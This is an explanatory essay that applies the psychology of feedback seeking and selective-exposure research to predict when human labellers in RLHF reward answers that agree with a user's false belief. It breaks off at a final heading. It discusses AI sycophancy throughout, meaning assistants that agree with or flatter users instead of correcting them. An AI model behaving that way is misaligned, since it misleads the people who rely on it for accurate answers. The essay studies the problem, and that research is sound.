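# What the psychology of feedback preference predicts about bias in human preference labels

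## How preference labels are collected and how they can reward agreement

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on human opinion. A person reads a prompt (the message a user sends) and two candidate answers, and marks the better one. The record of that judgment is called a preference label, and the person who makes it is a labeller. Developers collect thousands, sometimes millions, of labels and adjust the assistant to produce more answers like the ones labellers chose. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

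Developers collect preference labels because they cannot write down what people want from an answer precisely enough for a computer to optimise it, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method. People can still recognise a good answer when they see one. A 2026 statistical review with the same main title adds that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

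Preference labels are easy to collect, but they record only which answer a labeller picked, not why. The labeller may have picked it because it was accurate, clear, or in agreement with what the user already thought. If labellers pick answers often enough just because they agree with the user, training will push the assistant towards agreeing with people who are wrong. Psychologists have studied for decades when people want confirmation and when they want the truth, and their work gives some basis for predicting what labellers will do.

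### One label from start to finish

Suppose a home cook tells an AI assistant that she always sears a steak first, because searing seals in the juices, and asks how long to sear each side. Her belief is common but false. A seared crust is not watertight, and the sizzle in the pan is the sound of juice escaping and boiling off. The assistant produces two answers, both of which suggest two minutes a side. The first tells her that she is right and explains that a hot pan forms a crust that locks the moisture in. The second explains that the crust does not hold in the juices, but that searing is worth doing for the flavour and a steak stays moist if it isn't overcooked.

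A labeller reads two answers and picks one. Some teams ask for more than a choice. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's labellers also marked how much better the chosen answer was, on a four-step scale whose lowest step was "negligibly better" or unsure. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labellers rank between four and nine answers at once, then split each ranking into pairs, so that a ranking of nine answers produced 36 pairs.

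If the labeller prefers the answer that agrees with the cook, the dataset gains an entry containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Developers use such entries to train a reward model, which scores answers. It is typically a language model altered to take in a prompt and an answer and output a single number instead of text. During training, the developers run both steak answers through the model and adjust it so that the chosen one scores higher. They use a standard formula that converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a labeller would choose one answer over the other.

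A single label about steak barely changes the reward model. But if labellers also prefer the agreeing answer when the user is wrong about tax law, the causes of the First World War and the right dose of a painkiller, the preferred answers have agreement in common. The reward model may then score agreement highly on prompts that no labeller saw. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) call the result an "agreement is good" heuristic in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

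The last step is to train the assistant itself. The assistant generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty when the assistant drifted from the original model, to limit the damage from optimising too hard against an imperfect score. The reward model replaces the human labellers at this stage, and it carries over whatever leanings their choices contained.

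Developers vary this process. For part of its training, Meta's team sampled several answers to each prompt and trained the assistant on the highest-scoring one. Direct preference optimisation trains the assistant directly on the labels, without a reward model, so bias in the labels can still affect the assistant. Developers can also use other signals alongside human labels, including judgments by AI models. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes a ChatGPT update whose training used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each click rates a single answer, so it is not a preference label, but users can still click thumbs-up because they enjoy being agreed with.

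### When agreeing is a fault

The two steak answers form a mixed comparison because one agrees with the user's stated view and the other corrects or questions it. Many comparisons are not mixed, such as a choice between two pancake recipes or between two answers that both repeat the error about searing. Shapira and colleagues single out mixed comparisons, which they call "mixed pairs", because only these set agreement against correction. When both answers agree with the cook, the labeller's choice shows which is better written, but not whether the cook should have been corrected.

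A cook who writes that she sears her steaks because browning improves the flavour is right, and a labeller who prefers an answer that agrees with her to one that disputes the point has done the job well. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes this genuine agreement from sycophantic agreement. Let *c* be the user's claim, *y* the model's answer and *y\** the true answer. The model agrees when *y* = *c*, and the agreement is genuine if *c* = *y\** and sycophantic if *c* ≠ *y\**. Saying yes to a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5 is sycophantic, but saying yes would be genuine agreement if the user had said 6. So nobody can tell the two apart from the model's answer without considering the user's claim.

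Agreement bias therefore means a labeller's tendency to favour the agreeing answer in mixed comparisons where the user's view is wrong or unsupported. Unsupported views include those that no one can yet call false, such as a first-time novelist's certainty that their book will be a bestseller. A single choice isn't enough to show a tendency. A labeller might have picked the agreeing steak answer because it was shorter or clearer about the timing, while regretting its mistake about the juices.

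Preference labels can teach a reward model to favour agreement even when the labellers have no bias towards it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reason but still create a general link between agreement and reward. If users are mostly right, answers that agree with them will mostly be the better ones. A reward model that cannot tell when users are wrong may then reward agreement with them regardless.

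Sycophancy in a model corresponds to agreement bias in labellers. It is a tendency to agree with or flatter the user when it should correct them. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the term in AI research to Ajeya Cotra, who in 2021 compared some possible AI systems to people who will do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy". *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave the definition that caught on, which is answers that match the user's beliefs in preference to truthful ones. The terminology is still not fully settled. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) mentions one pair of researchers who replaced the word with "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of the same paper.

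The main dispute is over how broadly to define sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) would count an answer as sycophantic if affirming the user has replaced independent judgment, even if the answer contains no factual error. That seems right for the novelist, whose forecast is not yet false but still warrants some doubt. The definition excludes politeness, warmth and empathy on their own, so an answer can praise the cook's taste in steak while correcting her physics.

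A false "yes" from a model is not necessarily sycophancy either. If the model would have told anyone who asked that searing seals in juices, the error is a failure of competence. Shapira and colleagues set such errors aside for this reason. A similar question arises about the people who supply the labels.

### Where the labeller stands

The person choosing between the two steak answers could be the cook who asked the question. An author-labeller judges answers to a prompt they wrote. Anthropic's researchers collected labels this way for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Paid workers typed a message to the model, saw two answers, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation. Meta's labellers for Llama 2 also wrote their own prompts. *Users as Annotators* (2025) considers author-labellers who are ordinary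 chatbot users. They get two answers to a real question and say which is better.

The two kinds of author-labeller may have little in common psychologically. A paid worker who has to write varied prompts can type the claim about searing without believing it or caring about it. The real cook is about to cook a steak and may have given friends this advice for years. She certainly has a view to defend, while the worker may not.

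An independent labeller judges answers to someone else's prompt, and those judgments depend a good deal on the labeller's instructions. The instructions in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tell labellers to imagine that they sent the prompt themselves and to answer the question "how happy would you be with each of the responses?" Labellers who follow these instructions have to guess how the user would feel, or how they themselves would feel in the user's situation. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), users rated their own conversations, and outside readers rated the same conversations as if they had been the users.

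The other option is for the labeller to judge as an outsider. In an experiment by Sharma and colleagues, a user states a misconception, one answer agrees persuasively, and another corrects it with an explanation. The labeller is expressly not that user. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five independent labellers judged each pair of answers and justified their choice in a sentence or two. The prompts came largely from other people's chats. An outsider has no pride invested in the cook's theory of steak, but may misread what she wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own data, since most of their prompts came from customers rather than labellers.

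In practice, these positions are not always kept separate. In the written instructions for their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues mostly treat the labeller as an outsider. They ask for truthful answers, including answers that refute a question's false premise. But for borderline cases, where the decision is hardest, they put the labeller in the user's position by asking which answer the labeller would rather receive from a customer assistant. Descriptions of a dataset can also confuse the positions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that Anthropic's workers chose "as if they had written the requests", but by Anthropic's own account the workers did write them.

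Position also doesn't determine what standard a labeller applies. For the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers told labellers to go only by their own opinion and personal preferences. A labeller who likes agreement and rewards it is following those instructions.

### Why a labeller picks the agreeing answer

One explanation for a labeller choosing the agreeing answer is a wish for confirmation. The cook has seared her steaks for years, so she enjoys reading that she was right and would not get that pleasure from the correcting answer. The wish could have several motives, such as protecting a good opinion of oneself or keeping a familiar belief. Its distinguishing feature is that it can decide the choice even when the labeller suspects that the other answer is closer to the truth.

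Shapira and colleagues suggest that an independent labeller may favour the answer that seems more supportive or face-saving for the user, even without sharing the user's belief. The labeller is then guessing what kind of feedback the user wants and may guess wrong, since the user might have preferred to be corrected.

Another labeller picks the answer that agrees with the user because he also believes that searing meat seals in the juices. He may be trying to choose the accurate answer, but the one that corrects the user looks wrong to him. Shapira and colleagues call this self-agreement. It doesn't require vanity, only a misconception that the user and labeller share, which is more likely when the misconception is popular.

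A third labeller has never thought about steak and can't tell which of two fluent, confident, contradictory answers is right. Sharma and colleagues deliberately created this situation by barring labellers from the internet and other means of checking facts. Ordinary labelling can come close to it, since Anthropic told its workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue more generally that people will answer a question without having a real opinion on it, and that developers then treat the answer as a preference. If such a labeller chooses at random, her labels add noise but don't favour agreement or disagreement. If agreeing answers tend to be smoother or more persuasive, however, they will win more than half the time, even if nobody involved wants confirmation.

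A labeller who only wants confirmation, one who shares the user's error, and one who cannot tell which answer is true all give the same label. Only the first does so because of a feedback preference. The other two lack knowledge, and might gladly accept the correction if someone showed them that it was correct.

The difficulty is worst for author-labellers. A cook who believes what she wrote shares the user's error because she is the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels from authors will produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent labellers, but their argument relies on shared error and does not require the author to enjoy hearing that she is right. So even if author-labellers were more biased, that alone would not show that they wanted confirmation. It would be more informative to compare the cook with an independent labeller who holds the same false belief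 about searing, since both would find the correction implausible but only the cook would be the person corrected.

The explanations also call for different remedies. Reference material may help labellers who cannot tell whether a response is correct, and perhaps those who share the error. It is less useful for labellers who would rather not consult it.

When does wanting confirmation, rather than sharing the error or not knowing the facts, lead labellers to prefer an answer that agrees with a wrong or unsupported view over one that corrects it? Which labellers should developers choose, and how should they set the task, so that labellers prefer the correction when they should?

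## What theories of feedback seeking predict about labels

A student who has written an essay can show it to a gentle friend or a blunt one, and ask what works or what needs fixing. Theories of feedback seeking explain such choices by the motives behind them. Related theories explain when people protect their beliefs, on any subject, and when they test them. Psychologists didn't develop these theories with preference labels in mind, so we have to derive their predictions about the cook and her steak. On some points, the theories make opposite predictions.

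### Three motives for feedback about oneself

The oldest of the three ideas is that people like to hear good things about themselves. In *Self-Enhancement and Self-Protection*, Alicke and Sedikides (2009) distinguish between wanting to see oneself more positively and wanting to avoid seeing oneself negatively. A novelist acts on the first motive by asking a reader to name the best chapter, and on the second by keeping the manuscript away from a harsh critic.

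*Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?* (Swann, Pelham and Krull, 1989) compares two versions of self-enhancement theory. In the simple version, everyone seeks favourable feedback equally. In the compensatory version, people who think badly of themselves seek it more because they get so little of it. Swann and his co-authors found a good deal of evidence for the simple version and little for the compensatory one, so the predictions below use the simple version.

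William Swann's self-verification theory holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when that view is unflattering. Swann and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that a stable self-view helps people predict what will happen in everyday life, and feedback that contradicts it makes them worry that they don't know themselves. The second is practical. Someone whose colleagues overrate her will face demands she can't meet, so she may prefer them to know her limits. Both reasons apply most strongly to firmly held self-views.

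The psychologist Yaacov Trope developed the theory of self-assessment, the motive to find out the truth about oneself. Its central concept is diagnosticity, which is how well a result separates people who have an ability from people who lack it. A test that everyone passes has no diagnosticity. Trope and Brickman (1975), in *Difficulty and diagnosticity as determinants of choice among tasks*, reasoned that people who want information about themselves should choose a very easy or very hard task over a moderate one whenever the easy or hard task is more diagnostic. Strube and Roemmele, in *Self-Enhancement, Self-Assessment, and Self-Evaluative Task Choice*, contrast self-assessment, in which people seek accurate information whatever it implies about them, with self-enhancement, in which they want it only if it is also flattering.

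Generic praise from an AI assistant has low diagnosticity. If the assistant would call any essay "compelling", the word carries no information about this one. A labeller with a strong self-assessment motive should prefer an answer that identifies the paragraph where the argument fails, or the one where it succeeds. Trope and Neter (1994), in *Reconciling Competing Motives in Self-Evaluation*, assumed that good experiences help people cope with the discomfort such answers can cause, and predicted that people would then be more willing to hear negative but useful feedback.

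### When flattery and agreement come apart

Flattering a user about their work means agreeing with them if they think well of it, but contradicting them if they think badly of it. Suppose one student tells the assistant "my essay is good" when it is weak, and another says "my essay is bad" when it is sound. Both students believe what they say, and both label the answers to their own prompts.

| Student's view | Truth | Self-enhancement favours | Self-verification favours | Self-assessment favours |
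|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My essay is good" | It is weak | Praise, which agrees | Praise, which agrees | Criticism, which corrects |
| "My essay is bad" | It is sound | Praise, which corrects | Criticism, which agrees | Praise, which corrects |

The first student's label is consistent with both confirming motives, so only the second student's choice can distinguish between them. This problem is common because most people think well of themselves. In *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, Kwang and Swann (2010) put the share at roughly 70 per cent in samples not selected for self-esteem. They argue that many apparent demonstrations of self-enhancement may therefore be self-verification by people with high opinions of themselves.

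Researchers also haven't settled which motive is strongest. Sedikides (1993), in *Assessment, enhancement, and verification determinants of the self-evaluation process*, concluded that self-enhancement was the strongest of the three, followed by self-verification, but the meta-analysis by Kwang and Swann found that neither of those two dominates across all kinds of response.

A third student says "my essay is bad" and is right. Self-enhancement theory predicts that the student will prefer an answer that calls the essay good, which is flattering but false and contradicts the student's own view. Because that view was correct, the resulting label doesn't count as agreement bias, but it still rewards the model for flattery. An auditor who records only whether the preferred answer agreed with the user will miss this. If some labellers prefer praise and others prefer to have their self-criticism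 confirmed, their labels may also cancel out in a count of agreement, making the dataset look unbiased.

Self-verification theory also applies only when people believe what they say about themselves. If a student calls their essay bad out of modesty, or in the hope that someone will protest, the theory doesn't predict that they will prefer an answer that agrees. The self-view must also concern the same attribute as the feedback. Swann and colleagues argue that views of specific attributes, rather than global self-esteem, drive self-verification, so a confident person who is sure that writing is their weak point should still want an honest evaluator to say so.

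### Protecting a belief and getting it right

The cook's belief about searing is mainly about cooking rather than herself, so the theory that fits it best is Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance. Dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, by Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, summarises Festinger's claim that once people commit to an attitude, belief or decision, they gather information that supports it and neglect information that doesn't, to avoid or relieve this discomfort. This preference for supportive information is called the congeniality bias, and researchers on selective exposure study it by letting people choose what to read.

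Hart and colleagues note two accounts of the discomfort, one attributing it to the conflict alone and the other to a threat to the self, such as the thought that one is poorly informed. The cook could feel both kinds of discomfort, because the correction contradicts what she believes about steak and implies that she has been giving her friends bad advice.

People don't always protect their beliefs, so later psychologists added a second motive. Shelly Chaiken and two co-authors distinguished defence motivation, the desire to protect an existing view, from accuracy motivation, the desire to reach a correct one. They also proposed a third, impression motivation, the desire to get on well with other people.

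Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, explains how such motives could change what a person concludes. People who want to be accurate think harder and use the methods of reasoning they consider most appropriate. People who want a particular conclusion use whichever methods seem likely to produce it. They can't simply believe what they like, so they search their memory selectively for support and try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. The cook might recall a dry steak that she failed to sear, forget the juice that sizzled away from all the steaks she did sear, and feel that she has weighed the evidence fairly.

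A labeller who wants confirmation need not knowingly choose a false answer. She may sincerely judge that the answer that corrects her is long-winded and poorly supported, and would give those reasons if asked. In that case, her wish for confirmation has produced, or at least preserved, the factual error. Not every label can be classified as caused by motive or by ignorance, so the predictions below concern the conditions under which agreement bias should rise or fall.

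### Ten predictions for mixed comparisons

Each prediction assumes that all else is equal and that the labeller holds the view stated in the prompt, as a sincere author-labeller does. The second assumption matters because an independent labeller who thinks the user is wrong has the opposite view to defend, so defence motivation would lead them to prefer the correction.

1. Agreement bias rises when the claim concerns the labeller's own conduct, work or identity. A labeller who wrote "I handled the row with my sister well" has more to lose from correction than one who wrote that the Danube is Europe's longest river (it's the Volga). Self-enhancement predicts this for claims that flatter the labeller, and so does the version of dissonance theory that stresses threats to the self. Self-assessment works against it, since a correction about oneself is also the more informative kind.

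2. Agreement bias rises with value relevance, through defence motivation. Hart and colleagues give euthanasia and abortion as examples of issues tied to lasting values. Someone who opposes the death penalty on principle and cites a doubtful statistic about it should resist correction of the statistic more than a person who picked it up for a quiz.

3. Agreement bias falls with outcome relevance, through accuracy motivation. A labeller who is about to take a painkiller has good reason to prefer the right dose to the dose she had in mind. The prediction is cleanest when neither answer is more welcome than the other. A patient who hopes that a lump is harmless has a great deal riding on the truth and also badly wants one particular answer. Nor does wanting to be accurate guarantee accuracy. Kunda points out that it reduces bias only if people have a better way of reasoning available, and a labeller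 with no means of checking a dose may not.

4. Agreement bias rises with commitment, through defence motivation. People become attached to a view by choosing it freely, putting effort into it or explaining it to others. The cook who has taught a class on searing should find the correction harder to take than one who read the claim last week.

5. Agreement bias falls with confidence in the belief. This looks odd at first, but the reasoning of Hart and colleagues is that people who feel unable to refute a challenge have more need to guard against it. Someone who feels sure of her ground can read the opposing case without much discomfort.

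6. Certainty about a self-view raises the wish for confirmation, whether the self-view is good or bad. This comes from self-verification. It predicts more agreement bias from a labeller who is firmly and wrongly convinced of being a fine manager, and also from one who is firmly and wrongly convinced of being a poor one.

7. Agreement bias rises after a recent challenge to the view. Dissonance theory predicts it, because the challenge creates a conflict that supportive information can relieve. If the cook's brother-in-law mocked her theory at lunch, the agreeing answer should appeal to her more at dinner. A mixed comparison contains a challenge of its own, so by extension the agreeing answer may gain from coming second, after the labeller has read the correction.

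8. Usefulness to a current task favours whichever answer is more useful. Accuracy motivation predicts this, and the sign depends on the task. Someone preparing for a debate needs the other side's arguments, while someone writing an essay in support of a position needs arguments for it. Timing matters in a similar way. Gregg, Hepper and Sedikides (2011), in *Quantifying self-motives*, cite findings that people prefer accurate feedback before a decision and positive feedback after it, and that they prefer accurate feedback about traits they can change. Agreement bias should therefore be lower for a draft that the user can still revise than for one already submitted.

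9. Risk of rejection by the evaluator moves labellers with a negative self-view away from agreement and towards praise. Kwang and Swann reason that people need a continuing relationship in order to keep receiving feedback that confirms their self-views, and that they also want acceptance for its own sake. When criticism might mean that the other person is about to leave, even people who agree with it should prefer something kinder.

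10. Haste has the same effect as rejection risk on these labellers, for a different reason. Recognising praise takes one step, but to tell whether it fits, a person has to compare it with a self-view. Ashokkumar and Swann, in *The Saboteur Within*, argue that someone who lacks the time or attention for the comparison will simply take the praise. Labellers who rush should therefore reward flattery more, and confirmation of self-criticism less.

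### Certainty and justification

Predictions 4, 5 and 6 all concern what people might call certainty, but they differ in sign. Hart and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for commitment and confidence, which should have opposite effects but often occur together. Each prediction therefore holds only when the other factor is at a moderate level. The cook who taught the class is probably both more attached to her view and more confident in it than other cooks. If a developer asked her "how certain are you?" on a scale from one to seven, her answer would reflect both, and the developer might find no relation with agreement bias even if both predictions were right.

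The conflict between what the theories predict for confidence and for certainty about a self-view is harder to resolve. It disappears when the belief isn't about the labeller, because self-verification then doesn't apply. But "I am good at explaining things" is a firm self-view that its holder may also feel able to defend. Defence motivation implies that this person can tolerate criticism, while self-verification implies that they will look for confirmation. I can't see a way to work out from the theories alone whether confidence strengthens or weakens the preference for confirmation in such cases.

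The theories also make opposite predictions about asking people to justify themselves. According to Hart and colleagues, having to justify a view to an audience makes people more committed to it, which should strengthen the bias. According to Kunda, expecting to have to justify a judgment motivates people to be accurate, which should weaken the bias. Both can be right if the effect depends on whether the person has already taken a side. A cook who must defend her claim about searing becomes more attached to it. A labeller who knows in advance that he must explain his choice between two answers has a reason to read both carefully. He needs to know in advance because, in the experiments Kunda reviews, asking people to justify their judgments made no difference if the request came after they had seen the evidence.

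### From choosing feedback to judging answers

In a typical selective exposure experiment, people choose from a list of titles or summaries, and can avoid an unwelcome argument by not picking it. A labeller has normally read both answers before choosing, so she can't avoid an unwelcome argument by preferring the answer that agrees with her. Hart and colleagues deliberately left out studies of how much people liked material they had already seen, which is closer to what a labeller reports.

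The difference can reverse a prediction. When a correction comes from an expert and is hard to dispute, defence motivation gives people deciding what to read a stronger reason to avoid it. Kunda's account implies that people who have already read it will be less likely to reject it, because a good argument is harder to argue against. Agreement bias in labels should then be smallest where the correction is most convincing, at least for labellers who can follow it. Kunda's theory is safer to rely on here because it concerns how people evaluate evidence.

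The theories of feedback about oneself apply to fewer cases. They apply directly when a user asks about their own essay, decision or quarrel, but many prompts are about subjects like tax law or cooking. A correction about tax law affects a user's self-image only if they take some pride in knowing about tax. Independent labellers judge feedback about somebody else, so it doesn't bear on their self-image at all. Predictions 1, 6, 9 and 10 therefore apply mainly to author-labellers, and only to those who meant what they wrote.

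The idea of rejection also applies poorly to labelling, because an assistant can't leave a user in the way that a partner can. Prediction 9 therefore suggests that people who think badly of their work should feel fairly free to prefer an answer that agrees with that opinion. Labelling resembles laboratory experiments on feedback seeking in this respect. Kwang and Swann observe that participants in those experiments usually dealt with a stranger in whom they had little investment, and probably wanted to finish with as little effort or distress as possible. The same may well be true of many paid labellers.

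An employer can reject a paid labeller by withholding work, so the labeller may want to make a good impression. This impression motivation can push labels in either direction. A labeller who thinks the company wants a warm, agreeable assistant has a reason to choose the response that agrees, while one who expects the company to check labels against the facts has a reason to choose the response that corrects. Hart and colleagues found too little suitable research on this motive to analyse it, but note that its effect should depend on whom a person hopes to impress.

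The wording of the task also matters, because people don't always enjoy the feedback they choose. Swann and colleagues report that people with negative self-views seek unfavourable feedback and then feel just as bad as anyone else when they get it. A labeller with a negative self-view might mark the critical answer as better when asked to judge accuracy, but the flattering one when asked to judge how happy each answer would make the user, as some instructions require.

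## Experiments on choosing information that supports or challenges a belief

In a 1961 study, J. S. Adams asked mothers whether heredity or upbringing does more to shape a child's development. Each mother could then choose to hear a speech for either side, and most chose the one that agreed with their view. Hart and colleagues describe the study as one of the first tests of the congeniality bias.

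Most later experiments follow the same plan. Participants state an attitude or belief, report a habit such as smoking, or make a decision, for instance whether a shop should extend its manager's contract. The experimenter then shows them a list of titles or short summaries, typically half supporting their position and half challenging it, and counts how many of each they ask to read. The most common list had two titles on each side, so the cook might have seen two articles on how searing keeps a steak juicy and two on why it doesn't.

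### How strong the preference is

Early reviewers doubted that the bias existed. Soley (1981), in *A Set Theory Investigation of the Selective Exposure Hypothesis*, reports that Sears and Freedman examined fourteen laboratory studies in 1965 and found that only three supported it. By the mid-1980s, other reviewers had concluded that the bias does appear, but more under some conditions than others. Hart and colleagues were the first to pool the results. Their 67 reports contained 91 studies, which they divided into 300 separate groups of participants, just under 8,000 people in all.

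The average effect was *d* = 0.36 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.34 to 0.39). The statistic *d* measures a difference in standard deviations; zero would mean no preference, and a negative number would mean a preference for the opposing side. Hart and colleagues convert this effect to an odds ratio of 1.92, which means that if people can pick only one article, about 66 in 100 pick the supporting one and 34 the opposing one. Albarracín, a co-author, told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out the other side about one time in three.

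*Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* gives the same figure as 1.92 supporting pieces for every opposing piece. The odds ratio doesn't translate so directly into a ratio of pieces when people can pick as many articles as they like. If 60 per cent of participants ask for a supporting article, an odds ratio of 1.92 implies that 44 per cent ask for an opposing one.

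The average also does not describe most of the experiments very well. The effect ranged from −1.50 in one group to 3.32 in another, so it depends heavily on the conditions.

### What strengthens and weakens it

Hart and colleagues coded every group on a list of moderators, which are conditions that may change the size of an effect. They compared averages across all the groups, then repeated each comparison using only studies that had varied that moderator. The second comparison reduces the influence of other differences between studies, but it uses far fewer groups.

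| Moderator | Effect (*d*) across all groups | Effect (*d*) in studies that varied it |
|---|---|---|
| Value relevance | High 0.51, low 0.24 | High 0.80, low 0.33 |
| Commitment | High 0.42, smaller at moderate and low | High 0.43, moderate 0.24, low 0.15 |
| Confidence | High 0.23, moderate 0.37, low 0.45 | High 0.19, moderate 0.29, low 0.53 |
| Closed-mindedness | High 0.69, low 0.11 | High 0.69, low 0.11 |
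| Experience just before choosing | Challenge 0.27, neither 0.38, support 0.16 | Challenge 0.27, neither 0.15, support 0.16 |
| Quality of supporting material | High 0.41, moderate 0.37, low 0.00 | High 0.55, low −0.01 |
| Quality of opposing material | High 0.40, moderate 0.37, low 0.01 | High 0.38, low 0.13 |
| Outcome relevance | High 0.39, low 0.35 | High 0.22, low 0.28 |
| Whether the view could still be changed | Yes 0.37, no 0.36 | Yes 0.10, no 0.18 |
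| More useful side | Supporting 0.54, equal 0.38, opposing −0.39 | Supporting 0.54, equal 0.19, opposing −0.39 |

Defence motivation predicts a stronger preference for supporting information on issues tied to lasting values, and the preference was about twice as strong on those issues as on others. The effects were 0.48 for religion and 0.46 for politics, compared with 0.20 for decisions about organisations and business.

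Commitment also strengthened the bias. In an experiment by Frey and Wicklund, some people chose to do the tedious task of writing out random numbers, while the experimenters assigned it to others. The preference for supporting information ranged from 0.50 to 1.53 in the four groups who had chosen the task, and from −0.40 to 0.47 in the four groups who had no choice.

The results for confidence are less settled. On average, confident people showed less bias, as predicted, but Hart and colleagues grouped together as confident people whose judgment an experimenter had praised, people in a good mood, and people who were not anxious by temperament. In two earlier studies, Brechan, a co-author, had measured people's confidence in their own attitudes. The confident participants in those studies showed more bias, with effects of 1.72 and 1.79, compared with 1.07 and 0.99 for the unconfident participants.

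Confidence and commitment overlap, as Hart and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, and this may explain the conflict. An experimenter can use false praise to raise people's confidence without changing their commitment. A questionnaire about confidence may measure both, and the effect of commitment may then outweigh that of confidence.

Albarracín and Mitchell (2004), in *The Role of Defensive Confidence in Preference for Proattitudinal Information*, measured defensive confidence, the narrower belief that one can defend one's views against attack. People with more of it had a weaker preference for supporting material and were more likely to change their minds after encountering opposing arguments, which they had presumably expected to refute. A developer who wants to know whether labellers will tolerate correction might therefore learn more by asking whether they could defend their view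 than by asking how sure they are of it.

The gap between closed-minded and open-minded people is large, but the estimate comes from six groups of each. Experimenters measured closed-mindedness with questionnaires on dogmatism, authoritarianism and the habit of avoiding threatening thoughts.

Challenging people's views beforehand affected their bias less than dissonance theory predicts. People who had just read support for their view showed less bias than people who had read neither support nor challenge, at least across all the groups, but a challenge did not reliably increase bias. In one of Frey's experiments on the shop manager, participants could choose as many articles as they liked, and the effect was 0.40 for those who had read nothing beforehand, 0.54 after opposing information and −0.23 after supporting information. When the number of choices was limited, reading opposing information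 lowered the bias from 0.91 to 0.44, and reading supporting information again removed it. If labelling works the same way, a labeller who reads the agreeing answer first may be more willing to accept the correction. There is less reason to think that reading the correction first would make labellers return to the agreeing answer.

The quality of the material usually meant the expertise of its source. In a 1969 experiment that Soley describes, Lowin attributed the strong messages to a panel of business experts and the weak ones to high school sophomores. Participants preferred supporting messages when the messages were strong (0.52 and 0.64, depending on their confidence) and opposing messages when they were weak (−0.50 and −0.18). People seem willing to read the other side when they expect it to be easy to refute.

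Four variables moderate the effect in every version of the analysis: value relevance, commitment, the quality of the supporting material and the relative usefulness of the two sides. Confidence, closed-mindedness and prior challenge look like weaker moderators under a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies and is therefore a better guide to future studies.

### Having something at stake

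Hart and colleagues found no evidence that people choose more evenly when they have a practical stake in being right, although accuracy motivation predicts this. The difference between high and low outcome relevance was small and not statistically significant, either across all groups or in the studies that varied it. Under the random-effects model, the bias was larger when more was at stake (0.48 against 0.33), but that difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for value relevance, which tended to accompany outcome relevance.

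Several of the studies may not have tested the prediction fairly, because they compared smokers with non-smokers and counted smokers as the people for whom the outcome mattered. Whether cigarettes cause cancer does matter more to smokers, but they would also like the answer to be no, and they have a habit to defend. In four studies by Brock and Balloun, the effect was between 0.74 and 1.21 for smokers and between −0.06 and 0.42 for non-smokers. The larger effect among smokers may reflect their wish for a particular answer rather than their need for an accurate one.

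Experiments with less threatening stakes have produced conflicting results. In one pair, students chose between an essay exam and an objective exam, and only some were told that they would sit the exam they chose. Soley reports that importance made no difference to what they wanted to read, but Hart and colleagues' figures for the second experiment show a somewhat larger bias when the choice counted. Lowe and Steiner had women choose which of two men they would prefer to date, then offered them favourable and unfavourable comments about both. Among women who could not change their choice, those who expected a real date preferred the opposing information (−0.53), while those who did not expect one preferred the supporting information (0.28).

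On this evidence, reminding labellers that their work has consequences can't be counted on to make them fairer.

Most of the analyses found no effect of being able to change one's mind, and in the random-effects model the bias was larger for views that people could still reverse (0.47) than for views they couldn't (0.32). This is some evidence against the prediction that users will be more open to criticism of a draft they can revise, although revising a draft is different from reversing a decision.

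### Preparing for a debate

Usefulness was the only moderator that could reverse the average preference. The best-known experiment is Canon's, from 1964. By Soley's account, participants read four case studies and answered a question about each. Canon told some of them that their answers were right and others that theirs were wrong, to raise or lower their confidence. After the last case, participants learned that they would have to defend their final answer, some in a debate and others by writing a simple paragraph. They could then choose articles that supported or opposed that answer.

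Confident people preparing for a debate preferred the opposing articles, with an effect of −0.55, while unconfident debaters slightly preferred the supporting ones, at 0.23. Among the writers, the effect was 0.32 for confident participants and 1.14 for unconfident ones. Switching from writing to debating therefore shifted the preference towards opposing articles by about 0.9 at either confidence level, and raising confidence shifted it in the same direction by about 0.8.

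Freedman repeated part of the experiment a year later, and only one of the two results replicated. Debaters again preferred opposing articles (−0.27 for confident participants and −0.29 for unconfident ones), while writers preferred supporting ones (0.34 and 0.35). Participants with neither task had almost no preference. Confidence made no difference.

The debaters may have been no more open-minded than the writers. Both groups had to defend their own answer, and each chose material that suited its task. A debater may read the other side's best argument only to find a way to rebut it.

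The average of −0.39 for cases where opposing material was more useful also deserves some caution, because four of its eleven groups come from one study by Hillis and Crano, in which people prepared a talk on abortion for the side they disagreed with. Those four groups have a simple average of about −0.76, and the other seven about −0.11. In a study by Clarke and James, people expecting a debate still preferred supporting material (0.47), slightly more than people expecting a discussion did (0.31). A practical need for the other side's arguments can cancel the bias, but seems to reverse it strongly only when people have to argue that side themselves.

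Labellers rarely need to use either answer. They won't cook the steak or debate the physics of searing, so the correcting answer is of no special use to them unless the instructions give them a reason to look for mistakes.

### Choosing for oneself and for someone else

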